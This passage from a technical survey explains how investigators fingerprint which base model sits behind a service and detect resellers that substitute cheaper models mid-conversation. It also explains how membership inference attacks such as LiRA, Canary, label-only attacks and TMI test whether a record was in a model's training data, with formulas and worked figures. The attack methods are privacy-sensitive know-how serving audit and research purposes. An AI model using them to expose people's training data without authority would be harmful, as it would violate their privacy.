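Other methods use ordinary prompts instead of transferring an optimised one. They send these prompts to both the candidate and the service, change the wording slightly, and compare how the answers change. This requires no weights, so it also works for candidates the investigator can only query.

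Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, call their version ZeroPrint. They take two code-completion prompts and make four variations of each by replacing words with similar ones. They send each of the ten prompts 20 times, 200 queries in all, and use a separate model to turn every prompt and answer into a list of 768 numbers. Then they estimate a matrix J that best predicts the change in the answer, Δy, from the change in the prompt, Δx:

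minimise over J: Σ ‖Δy − J·Δx‖² + α‖J‖².

The average of the two matrices is the model's fingerprint. Shao and colleagues motivate this with a proof that a gradient carries more information about a weight than the output does, though the proof covers only a single artificial neuron.

ZeroPrint estimates each matrix J, which has 768 × 768 (nearly 590,000) entries, from only four changes. These can show how the answer responds in at most four of 768 directions, so the estimated matrix is mostly an indirect record of those four responses.

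Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, drop the matrix and compare the responses directly. They use four code prompts and make four versions of each with typing errors, then send everything ten times, which again comes to 200 queries. Let rᵢ be the change in the candidate's answer after edit i, sᵢ the change in the service's answer, and r̄ and s̄ the averages over all K = 16 edits. Each change is scaled to length 1. The score is

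τ = (1/K) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · (sᵢ − s̄).

Suppose two edits move the candidate's answers by (1, 0) and (0, 1). If they move the service's answers the same way, τ is 0.5. If the service's two changes are swapped, τ is −0.5. If both edits move the service's answers by (1, 0), τ is 0, because subtracting the average removes any change shared by every edit.

Han and colleagues checked that this pairing matters by shuffling the service's changes among all the edits. The AUC fell from 0.776 to 0.494, which is no better than guessing.

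Both methods have been tested on LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 models and configurations that descend from seven pretrained models. It includes fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, and some with different system prompts. In the table, the SetPrint and LLM DNA scores come from Han and colleagues, and the others come from Shao and colleagues.

| Method | What it uses | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
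| SEF | Similarity of answers | 0.581 | 28.2% |
| LLMmap | Trained classifier on answers | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| MET | Distribution of answers | 0.661 | 32.9% |
| TRAP | Optimised prompts | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| ZeroPrint | Estimated gradients | 0.720 | 36.6% |
| SetPrint | Paired changes in answers | 0.776 | 40.3% |
| LLM DNA | Trained classifier on answers | 0.806 | 29.2% |
| REEF | Internal values (white-box) | 0.896 | 63.4% |

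LLM DNA has the highest AUC of the black-box methods, but SetPrint finds more true cases at the low false positive rate that an accusation requires. SetPrint still misses about 60% of true cases. If ten of 100 services descended from a candidate base model, it would find about four of them and wrongly flag about one other service.

These results look much worse than LLMPrint's, but neither comparison includes LLMPrint or RAFP. The methods that Shao and colleagues and Han and colleagues ran themselves were also limited to 200 queries per model, while LLMPrint without probabilities uses 30,000.

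### Starting from the service's own answers

System prompts interfere with any method that uses fixed questions. A medical assistant may refuse to complete code, and a long system prompt can affect the answer more than the question does. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) addresses this by building its test from the service's answers.

They first have another language model write a question that suits the service, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. The question should have a fairly settled answer, because an open request like a poem gives too much variation. They then compare the service with each candidate in three ways:

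- They put the same question to the candidate.
- They give the candidate the beginning of the service's answer, ask it to continue, and compare the continuation with what the service actually wrote. They do this from three starting points and use the best two results.
- They show both models the question and the service's answer, and ask a follow-up question.

A long extract from the service's answer carries much of the system prompt's influence, so the candidate starts from a similar position even though the investigator can't see the prompt. AdaptPrint scores each pair of answers for similar meaning and shared phrases, then adds up the scores.

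Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 models under 18 system prompts each, with 27 candidate models. AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 80.6% of the 216 cases and among the top five in 92.1% when it used three initial questions. This took six queries to the service and 405 to the candidates, and cost about four cents. With one initial question, it ranked the right model first in only 56% to 66% of cases.

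ZeroPrint scored 48.1% when its reference answers came from a general system prompt. With references from a range of other system prompts and only 12 candidates, it scored 78.2%, while AdaptPrint scored 87.0%. Much of ZeroPrint's difficulty seems to arise because the reference answers didn't match the service, though the shorter list of candidates also helped. Fixed questions can also be blocked before they reach the model. A filter for irrelevant requests stopped 112 of ZeroPrint's 180 questions but only three of the 54 written for AdaptPrint.

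A model's typical answer length can mislead AdaptPrint, which did badly on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 because that model's long answers shared a smaller proportion of their phrases with any other text. A different measure of overlap corrected 13 of the model's 18 cases but lowered the overall success rate to 32.4%. On two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each tested at six randomness settings, AdaptPrint ranked the original model first in eight of 12 cases. This is only a small test of whether AdaptPrint can trace a fine-tuned model to its base, since most of its targets were unmodified models.

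### Sequences of integers

Language models, like people, favour certain numbers when they try to write random ones. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models, including recent versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, for 294 integers between 1 and 355, chosen by instinct and without tools. They collected 5,036 answers and trained a classifier on how often each number appears and on patterns in the order.

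The classifier identified the right model 92.7% of the time from a single answer and 97.1% of the time from four. Given only the first 32 integers of one answer, it was right 50.3% of the time. Much simpler statistical classifiers reached about 91% with all 294 integers, so most of the information seems to be in simple patterns, such as which numbers a model produces most often.

That accuracy is high for one short query, but the setting was favourable because the classifier had trained on answers from all 51 models and could only choose among them. Meng and colleagues did not control the system prompts, conversation context or randomness settings, and they split the answers at random. Some of the accuracy could therefore come from differences in how they collected each model's answers. They also didn't test whether a company's fine-tuned version keeps the number habits of its base model,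 which an investigator would need to know to identify a hidden base model.

### Image generators

To identify the base model behind a text-to-image service, Compositional Semantic Fingerprinting (CSF) uses prompts that combine several concepts but leave the details open. The model has to fill in those details, and its choices reflect its training. Unusual combinations are useful because the operator's fine-tuning data is unlikely to contain them.

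Take the prompt "a pet in a vehicle". Suppose that candidate A draws a dog 70% of the time and candidate B does so 40% of the time. If the service draws 14 dogs in 20 pictures, that result is

(0.7/0.4)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.6)⁶ ≈ 40

times as likely under A as under B. Further prompts can strengthen the evidence, and the investigator can always invent new combinations. But the calculation only compares A with B. It would favour A just as strongly if the service used a third model that also liked dogs, and fine-tuning on photographs of cats could reverse it.

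Developers can also test for traces of their own training data, such as the order in which a language model saw its documents or the pictures an image model memorised, but these are membership tests.

### When the true model is not on the list

With one answer, 37 of the integer classifier's 55 errors named another model from the same developer. This suggests that it would probably label a new version of GPT that isn't on its list as an older GPT, which would be wrong but would still identify the developer. If the model came from a developer not on the list, the label would be misleading.

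AdaptPrint can return "none of these" because it accepts the best candidate only if its score exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin. To test this rule, Li and colleagues removed the true model from the list and counted how often the method still named a model. A larger margin rejected more of these false matches but also more correct ones. They recommend a margin of 0.01 or 0.0125, but they chose those values after seeing the results on the same cases, so performance on new services will probably be worse. The method may also reject a good match when the list contains two versions of the right model, because both can score highly and leave too small a gap between them.

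### When the model changes during a conversation

All of these methods assume that one model gives all the answers, but some services send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Others resell access to well-known models and have a motive to substitute cheaper ones.

Billing data can reveal a simple model substitution, because services often report how many tokens they counted in a request, and different models may divide the same text differently. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a simulation in which a service switched from GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o mini. In the simulation, the counts for five test prompts matched the stored reference exactly before the switch, then differed from it by between −7 and 23 tokens. Comparing counts can't detect a substitute that divides text in the same way, and a dishonest reseller could report false counts.

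*Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, November 2026) examines a less obvious kind of substitution, in which a reseller sends the first four turns of a conversation to the model the customer pays for and the rest to a cheaper one. Customers resend the whole conversation with every turn, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and switching models for those turns cut the reseller's bill by 52% to 61%.

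Tian trained a classifier to identify models from their writing and set its threshold to flag about 5% of honest replies. The table shows how often it detected that a reply did not come from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Substitute | In its own conversation | After taking over from Sonnet | After retraining the classifier on such handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
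| MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |

The substitutes were harder to detect because they had adopted Sonnet's style from the earlier turns. Across ten pairs of models, the handoff typically multiplied the classifier's odds in favour of the original model by nearly 700. Detection fell much less when the original model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol; for DeepSeek, it dropped only from 98% to 92%. Retraining did not improve detection of MiniMax, which was not in the classifier's training data.

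To find out what the substitutes were copying, Tian rewrote the earlier turns while keeping their content. Paraphrasing them with another model removed much of the effect, and rewriting them in a third model's style made the substitute sound more like that third model. This is good evidence that style, rather than subject matter, causes the shift. The effect lasted at least six turns after the handoff.

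Questions with short answers, such as a request for a random number, avoided this problem and detected every substitute, but they also flagged honest services. The investigator normally collects reference answers in new conversations, and a long conversation changes a model's answers even when no one has switched the model. When Tian asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose 3 in 94% of new conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. With thresholds from new conversations, these questions flagged 28% of long conversations with the real Sonnet and 100% of those with the real Gemma. A standard statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model rejected each of the nine honest models at least 55% of the time.

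This is a serious concern for integer fingerprints, which depend on the same kind of preference. An investigator who uses them should at least start a new conversation for every query. Asking the model for its name is not a reliable alternative, because DeepSeek identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and a suitable system prompt made every substitute model identify itself as the advertised one.

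Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, is to collect the references with the same history. At each turn under test, the investigator sends the conversation so far to the official version of the advertised model m times. They score all the replies for resemblance to that model and see where the reseller's reply ranks. If there are no ties, the result is

u = (number of references that score lower + V) / (m + 1),

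where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the reseller is honest, its reply is just one more sample from the same model, so every rank is equally likely and u is evenly spread between 0 and 1. This is true however crude the scoring is.

A single turn gives weak evidence. With m = 4, u falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time, even if the reply always ranks last. LINEUP therefore combines k turns with Fisher's statistic, −2 · Σ log u, which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom if the reseller is honest. Four turns with u = 0.1 each give 18.4, above the 5% threshold of 15.5, while four turns with u = 0.5 each give only 5.5.

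In tests on Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol with six pairs of models, the method detected 81% of the substitutions using four turns and 16 reference replies. The false positive rate was 5.6%, close to the intended 5%. The reference replies for Sonnet cost about $0.45 per conversation.

LINEUP requires access to the official model, run with the same randomness and reasoning settings the reseller uses. It tests only whether two models are the same, while RAFP and LLMPrint test whether one descends from the other. If an investigator had used LINEUP to compare Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, it would probably have reported a difference, correctly, because Cursor had trained the model further. But it would not have shown that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

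## Testing whether a record was in the training set

The simplest test of whether a record was in a model's training data uses the loss, −log p, where p is the model's confidence in the record's correct label. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the test flags every record whose loss is below some threshold as training data.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs and ran the loss-threshold test on both halves. The test was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, which should have been the most likely members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest losses, none were. A loss threshold can therefore show that a record was probably absent from the training set, but it can't show with any confidence that a record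 was present.

High confidence alone doesn't prove that a model trained on a photograph. Any competent model classifies an easy photograph, such as a clear picture of a lorry, with high confidence, whether or not that picture was in its training set.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' alternative, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), corrects for how difficult each record is. It has four steps:

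1. Train many shadow models, each on a random half of the available data. Every record is then in about half of the training sets, so it has as many IN models as OUT models, and the same shadow models serve for all the records.
2. Find each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit one normal curve to the values from the IN models and another to the values from the OUT models.
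4. Convert the target's confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the IN curve at that value by the height of the OUT curve:

   Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out).

Suppose that, for a blurred photograph of a dog, the IN models' values have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the OUT models' values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. (These means correspond to confidences of about 99.8% and 88%.) The target's confidence is 99.5%, so φ = log(0.995 / 0.005), or about 5.29. At that value the IN curve has a height of 0.311 and the OUT curve 0.024. The ratio is 13, so a model that trained on the photograph is 13 times as likely to give this answer as one that didn't.

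Suppose the target is also 99.5% confident about a clear picture of a lorry. For this picture, the IN models average 5.5 and the OUT models 5.0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is about 1.02, which is almost no evidence. A loss threshold would have treated the two pictures the same.

The second step converts the confidences because they crowd together just below 1, where a normal curve fits them poorly. For example, 0.99 and 0.999 are almost the same, but they convert to 4.6 and 6.9. Fitting normal curves also saves a great deal of computation. An investigator who only counted results from 128 OUT models could not measure a false positive rate below about 1 in 128, whereas a fitted curve gives estimates for values more extreme than any the shadow models produced. Those estimates depend on the tail having the shape of a normal curve, and the investigator has little data there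 to check this.

At a false positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of members. The metaclassifier method of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3%, and the loss threshold found none. Yet on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, all three were right between 59% and 64% of the time, so comparing only their accuracies would have hidden most of the difference.

Carlini and colleagues also added the parts of LiRA one at a time. Setting a separate threshold for each record raised the share of members found from 0% to 1.7%. Converting the confidences raised it to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each photograph as well raised it to 8.4%, because the target had trained on such copies.

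The attack still works when the attacker lacks some information about the target. It worked just as well when the shadow models' data had no overlap with the target's, though it found fewer members when the data came from a different source. Against a ResNet-34, using ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 shadow models lowered the share of members found from 5% to 4%. The attack's success fell most when the attacker guessed wrongly how the owner had altered the photographs during training.

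Using more than 64 shadow models brought only small gains. With fewer than 64, estimating one variance for all records worked better than estimating a separate one for each. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, trained a few models to imitate the particular target and report substantially better results than earlier attacks, with less than 5% of the computation.

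### When there are only OUT models

When no IN models exist for the disputed record, offline LiRA fits only the OUT curve and uses it to estimate how often a model not trained on the record would be at least as confident as the target.

For the dog photograph, the target's value is (5.29 − 2) / 1.5, or about 2.2, standard deviations above the OUT mean. An OUT model would give a value at least that high 1.4% of the time, so a test with a 1% false positive rate would not flag the photograph, even though the full comparison gave a ratio of 13. This test does not use the fact that models trained on the photograph typically give values near 6.

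Studies disagree on how large this loss is. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues found at most a fifth fewer members with the offline attack than with the online attack, which uses both IN and OUT models. Jebreel and Sánchez found a much larger gap on CIFAR-10, where the offline attack identified 3.3% of members and the online attack identified 10.3%. An investigator with only OUT models should probably plan for the larger loss.

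### Optimising the question

LiRA queries the target with the record itself or with simple copies of it. Training on an ordinary record changes the model's answer to these queries only slightly, which makes membership hard to detect. Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Canary in a Coalmine*, instead search for an altered image to which IN and OUT models respond as differently as possible. They send this image, which they call a canary, to the target in place of the record.

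Let y be the record's correct label and f(x) a model's confidence in y when it sees the image x. The search is to

minimise over x: (average of −log f(x) over the IN models) + (average of −log(1 − f(x)) over the OUT models).

The first term is small when the IN models assign high confidence to the label y for x, and the second is small when the OUT models assign it low confidence. If every model assigns y a confidence of 0.6, the total is 0.51 + 0.92 = 1.43. If the IN models assign 0.9 and the OUT models 0.2, the total is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. The offline form keeps only the second term.

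After the search, the investigator proceeds as in LiRA. They measure the shadow models' confidences on the canary, fit the curves and see where the target's confidence falls on them.

With no limit on x, Wen and colleagues easily found images that separated all the IN models from all the OUT models used in the search. On shadow models left out of the search, the confidences for these images were random, so the canaries would have been no use for testing a real target.

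Searching for an image that separates the IN shadow models from the OUT ones can overfit to those models. The pixels are the adjustable parameters, and the shadow models are the training examples. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 adjustable numbers, while Carlini and colleagues used at most 256 shadow models in their main experiments. If each model's response were linear in the pixels, the search could almost always find an image that split the models into any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. Finding an image that separates IN from OUT would then be no evidence that the image has anything to do with the record.

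Other searches in this field avoid the problem in different ways. Oh and colleagues had thousands of known networks and digit images of only 784 pixels. Chen and colleagues needed only one model because they had downloaded the layers they expected to find in the service. Testing for membership is harder because the target is a new model that resembles the shadow models but isn't a copy of any of them.

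Wen and colleagues use two remedies. The first is to calculate each step of the search from a few randomly chosen models (two IN and two OUT in their experiments). An image that exploits the quirks of two models will usually fail on the next two, so the search tends to find changes that work on many models. Using batches of two instead of 32 raised the share of members found by about two percentage points and needed much less memory, but did not stop the overfitting on its own.

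The second remedy is to start from the original record and keep every pixel value within a small distance ε of where it began. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) For CIFAR-10, ε is 2, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the canary looks almost exactly like the original. The reasoning is that training on a photograph mostly affects how a model treats images very close to it, so differences found there are more likely to come from the photograph.

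With ε = 1 the canaries were slightly less effective, and above 2 their performance fell quickly, even though the search objective kept improving on the shadow models as ε grew. An investigator who judged the canaries only by that objective would have picked bad ones, so some shadow models should always stay out of the search.

### What Canary gained

For each test, Wen and colleagues picked one of 65 similar models as the target and used the other 64 as shadow models. They tested 5,000 records with ten canaries each and averaged the results over five tests. The table shows the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%.

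| Dataset | LiRA, online | Canary, online | LiRA, offline | Canary, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.84% | 21.98% | 9.85% | 12.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.92% | 56.83% | 42.02% | 44.78% |
| MNIST | 3.95% | 5.23% | 2.66% | 3.06% |

Canary improves modestly on LiRA. In the online setting, it identifies about 220 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 members, compared with 178 for LiRA. The optimisation seems to be responsible, because adding random noise of the same size to the photographs had no effect (17.87% of members identified).

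The online gain on CIFAR-10 came from a wide ResNet. It was smaller on other architectures, at 2.3 percentage points on ResNet-18 and less than half a point on VGG-16 and ConvMixer. Wen and colleagues expected this order because some architectures learn nearly the same boundaries between classes each time they are trained, and a canary should transfer more easily between models with similar boundaries. But this doesn't explain why the offline gain was largest on VGG-16, where the share found rose from 9.8% to 15.2%.

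The offline gain also depended on the objective. Wen and colleagues tried six, and with four of them the attack found fewer members than plain LiRA did. The table shows the best one, which used the model's raw score for the correct label, before the model converts its scores to probabilities. Since this is the best of six, a new user might gain somewhat less.

Canary costs much more computation than querying mirrored copies. Wen and colleagues also expect it to be harder to apply to text.

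### When the service returns only labels

LiRA and Canary both need the target's confidence scores. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) describes a way to test membership when the service returns only its top label. The investigator collects data similar to the target's training data, relabels it with the target's predictions, and trains a shadow model on it. A low shadow-model loss on the disputed record suggests that the record was in the target's training set.

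This can work even though the shadow model never trained on the disputed record. The shadow model trained on labels from the target, so it learns roughly where the target draws the boundaries between classes. Li and Zhang found that a model's training records tend to lie further from those boundaries than other records do. The shadow model reproduces some of this pattern, so it is more confident about the target's training records than about other records.

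A natural baseline flags every record the target classifies correctly as a training record. On one CIFAR-10 target, this baseline had an AUC of 0.815, and the shadow-model attack had 0.94. On CIFAR-100 and a face dataset, the attack's advantage mostly disappeared. Li and Zhang think this is because they had relatively less shadow data for those two datasets, and the attack improved as they labelled more. The shadow model's design made little difference. The investigator can hold back some of the shadow data as known non-members to set the threshold.

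These AUCs are high, but they are weak evidence that the test could support an accusation that a model was trained on a particular record. The test applies one loss threshold to every record, and Carlini and colleagues found that this approach identified no members when they set a strict false positive rate. Li and Zhang mainly report AUC, which would not reveal this weakness.

They also describe an attack that needs no similar data. The investigator alters the record until the target changes its label, and treats a record that needs a large alteration as a likely member. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) reports that tests of this kind can take about 6,000 queries per record, and presents a method that needs only one. The investigator prepares the altered record using their own models and relies on the alteration also changing the target's label, which should happen less often for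 members than for non-members. Against a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, this method found at least seven times as many members as earlier label-only attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and at least 22 times as many at 0.1%.

### How likely a positive result is to be right

Someone with a positive result wants to know the chance that the record really was in the training data. This is the test's precision, and it depends on how common members are among the records tested. If a share π of them are members,

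precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

Suppose that an investigator tests 10,000 records with Canary, which on CIFAR-10 had a TPR of 21.98% at an FPR of 1%.

| | Half are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members tested | 5,000 | 100 |
| Members flagged | 1,099 | 22 |
| Non-members tested | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Non-members flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Precision | 96% | 18% |

The test is the same in both columns. Most research papers report results for an even split, but the situation of a person who wonders whether a company used their photograph may be closer to the second column. To reach 96% precision in that column, the test would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% at the same true positive rate.

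Canary finds more members than LiRA, but a record it flags is only slightly more likely to be a member than one LiRA flags. When 1% of the records are members, Canary's precision is 18% and LiRA's is 15%.

The score can be more informative than a yes or no. A likelihood ratio of 13, as for the photograph of the dog, multiplies the odds of membership by 13. A 50% chance beforehand becomes 93%, but a 1% chance becomes only about 12%. Other evidence can therefore matter more than a better test. If the owner can show that the company copied the website where the photograph appeared, the starting chance may be well above 1%.

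### Better-trained targets

The models in these experiments were unusually easy to attack. Jebreel and Sánchez trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways and attacked each kind with 256 shadow models. The first way followed the original LiRA experiments. The second added standard measures against overfitting, such as altering the photographs in more varied ways and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The third also started from a model pretrained on ImageNet.

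The table's TPR uses a threshold set with the target's own data, which an outsider wouldn't have. The precision figures use thresholds set on the shadow models alone, aiming for the same false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Training recipe | Accuracy on new photographs | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 10.27% | 99.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% |
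| Less overfitted | 94.1% | 2.72% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 21.6% |
| Less overfitted and pretrained | 97.0% | 0.52% | 83.8% | 37.3% | 5.2% |

The better recipes made the classifier more accurate and cut the share of members found by a factor of about 20. Operators have commercial reasons to use these recipes, so LiRA will often do worse on real services than on the classifiers that researchers usually attack. The third row covers only the records the operator trained on, not the ImageNet photographs used to train the pretrained model.

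A stricter threshold raises precision, but the actual false positive rate can far exceed the target. Jebreel and Sánchez also aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. On the less overfitted classifiers, thresholds set with shadow models produced an average rate of 0.033%, about 33 times the target, and the rate varied widely between target models. When 1% of the records were members, precision averaged 67%, and the test found only about one member in 450. Using one variance for all records lowered the false positive rate to about 0.002%, so unreliable estimates of the separate variances were part of the problem.

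They then repeated the whole procedure 12 times, changing only the random seeds, and for each run listed the records that the attack caught in at least one model. Of the 4,833 records that appeared on at least one list, only 367 (7.6%) appeared on all 12. Ranking the records by their typical likelihood ratios gave more consistent results. Lists made from the top 2.24% of each ranking had almost the same number of records common to all runs, but these made up 16.1% of all the records listed.

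This instability is mainly a problem for a developer who wants to find and protect the most exposed records. It matters less for a claim about one finished model, since a record can be exposed in that model even if it wouldn't be in the next. The time needed to train shadow models is an obstacle for everyone. Training 256 of them took about 29 hours, compared with seven minutes for a single model.

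Jebreel and Sánchez tested only LiRA, on small and medium-sized classifiers, so it is unknown whether Canary would keep its advantage of a few points on better-trained models. Its canaries exploit differences between IN and OUT models, and those differences shrink when a model overfits less.

### Errors in the measurements themselves

Even the results for overfitted models may be too favourable to the attack. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* points out that researchers usually draw all their training sets from one fixed pool. Two random halves of a pool share about half their records, so the resulting models are more alike than models trained on fresh data. The fitted curves are therefore too narrow, and the IN and OUT models look easier to tell apart than they are.

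If each training set contains N of the pool's N₊ records, the variance shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 − N/N₊. With halves, that is 0.5. For two normal curves, when the test simply compares their values with a threshold,

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the fraction in brackets is really 1, the AUC is 0.84. Halving both variances raises the fraction to 1.41 and the apparent AUC to 0.92. Dividing the measured variances by 0.5 removes most of the error, though it can correct too far, because some of the variation comes from random choices in training and not from the data. Carlini, Wen and Jebreel and their colleagues all trained on random halves in their main experiments, so their success rates are probably somewhat high.

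The same paper describes how a single threshold for all records fixes only the average false positive rate, which is a more serious problem for anyone making an accusation. An average of 1% could mean 10% for one record in ten and zero for the rest, and a claimant with one of the 10% records would have a much weaker case than they thought. Measuring each score in standard deviations from that record's OUT mean, as the offline form of LiRA does, largely evens out the rates. An investigator with enough OUT models can also check directly how often the test wrongly flags the disputed record.

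### Records that are much more exposed than average

Averaging over records can also make the attack look weaker than it is for some records. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* cites an experiment by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr in which, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for an individual record. Unusual records are generally the easiest to detect. When Carlini and colleagues added photographs with wrong labels to a training set, these were much easier to detect than ordinary ones, because a model would not give the wrong label unless it had trained on it.

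In medicine, the unusual records may belong to the patients whom exposure would harm most. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, found that attacks were disproportionately successful against underrepresented groups, which they defined by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or type of scan. The number of highly exposed patients also rose substantially with model size. A low average in a re-evaluation like that of Jebreel and Sánchez therefore doesn't mean that a patient with a rare disease is at low risk.

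Correctly identifying a record as training data doesn't always reveal anything private. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership* (2026) argues that an attacker can deduce a person's hidden attributes with certainty only under strict conditions, including that the dataset covers the whole population. But it accepts that membership itself can be private, as when the data come from an addiction clinic. These conditions don't matter to an owner who objects to the use of their work, because their complaint is about membership itself.

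A membership test on a medical model can also mislead when a patient has several records. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records also shifts a model's predictions on that patient's future records, which the model has never seen, even when the patient's health has changed. A membership test might therefore flag a new scan that was not in the training set because an older scan of the same person was. To guard against this, an investigator could train the OUT models on data that includes the patient's other scans but not the disputed one.

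## Testing pretraining data through a fine-tuned model

LiRA and Canary query the model that may have been trained on the disputed record, but outsiders often cannot access that model. Google's Vertex AI, for example, lets a company fine-tune a pretrained model on its own data without seeing the original model, and the company's customers can query only the fine-tuned version. A novelist who suspects that a developer pretrained a model on their chapter may be able to reach that model only through services that other companies built on it.

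*TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a fine-tuned model still reveals its pretraining data. In the paper's attack, Transfer Membership Inference (TMI), the investigator sends a record to the fine-tuned model and uses all the scores it returns to infer whether the record was in the pretraining data.

### Why a trace can survive

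Suppose the service computes h(f(x)), where f is the pretrained model, which the operator froze, and h is the operator's own layers. Even if none of h's labels fits x, h still returns scores for it. If training on x changed the features that f produces for x, those scores change too.

In one example, Abascal and colleagues pretrained models on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, including one for dugongs, which are large sea mammals. They then fine-tuned the models on Caltech 101, which has no dugong class. When tested on one particular dugong photograph, models pretrained on it were more confident in the labels "elephant" and "platypus" than models that weren't. The two groups were about equally confident in "scissors". An investigator would struggle to guess this pattern but can learn it from shadow models.

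### A simplified version of the problem

Abascal and colleagues explain the effect with a simpler problem in which training just means averaging. A developer has n records, each a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and a variance of 1 in every position. An operator has m records, far fewer, from a distribution whose mean differs from μ by ν. The operator wants to estimate its own mean but has little data, so it publishes a mixture of the two averages:

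α·x̄ + (1 − α)·ȳ,

where x̄ is the developer's average, ȳ is the operator's and α is the weight on the pretraining data.

The investigator wants to know whether a record c was among the developer's. They know μ and the expected value of the published average, and compute

z = Σ (published average − its expected value)ᵢ · (c − μ)ᵢ

over the d positions. If c was not among the developer's records, the two factors are unrelated and z averages 0. If it was, c has a weight of α/n in the published average. Each position then adds α/n to z on average, so z averages αd/n.

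Write v = α²/n + (1 − α)²/m for the variance of the published average in each position. The variance of z is then dv for a non-member and very slightly more for a member. The formula for the AUC of two normal curves gives

AUC = Φ((αd/n) / √(2dv + 2dα²/n²)).

(The last term should be half as large, but it is negligible here.)

With d = 12,000 (about the number of values in a 64 × 64 colour image), n = 1,000, m = 100 and α = 0.77, z averages 9.2 for members and has a standard deviation of about 3.7, so the AUC is 0.96. If α is 0.51 instead, the average falls to 6.1, the standard deviation rises to about 5.7, and the AUC is 0.78.

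The difference between the two tasks, ν, does not appear in this formula. It matters because it affects which α the operator should choose. The operator's average squared error is smallest when

α = d / (m(‖ν‖² + d/n) + d).

The best α is roughly 0.77 when the difference between the two tasks has length 5, and 0.51 when it has length 10. When the tasks are similar, the operator gains more by relying on the pretraining data, so the published result reveals more about that data. The result reveals less when the operator has plenty of its own data. With 1,000 records instead of 100 and a difference of length 5, the best α is 0.24 and the AUC falls to 0.78.

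The size of the pretraining set matters even more. With 100,000 pretraining records instead of 1,000, the same formulas give an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. Large pretraining sets may still be unsafe, because a neural network can memorise an unusual record in a way that an average can't, and large networks have far more than 12,000 weights. But the AUC of 0.96 depends on a small pretraining set, so it is weak evidence about a model trained on billions of documents.

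### The attack step by step

1. Pretrain many shadow models, each on a random half of the available pretraining data, as in LiRA.
2. Fine-tune each shadow model on data like the operator's, following the operator's recipe.
3. Send each shadow model several flipped or cropped copies of the disputed record. Keep all the scores, and convert each one as LiRA does.
4. Train a metaclassifier for this one record to distinguish the scores of models that pretrained on it from those of models that didn't.
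5. Send the same kinds of copies to the target, give its scores to the metaclassifier and average the results.

Abascal and colleagues pretrained 129 models for each of two datasets. Each model served in turn as the target, with the other 128 as shadow models. With 64 IN models, 64 OUT models and eight copies of the record, each metaclassifier learned from 1,024 sets of scores. Using 16 copies raised the AUC only from 0.777 to 0.784 and made the attack six times slower.

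### Why LiRA adapts badly

LiRA measures the model's confidence in the record's correct label, but the fine-tuned model may not have that label. Abascal and colleagues therefore also tried a version that uses the label in which the target is most confident. For the dugong, that might be "elephant". The investigator compares the target's confidence in "elephant" with the shadow models' confidence in the same label and ignores all other labels, including "platypus". On models fine-tuned on Caltech 101, this version had an AUC of 0.524, while TMI had 0.914.

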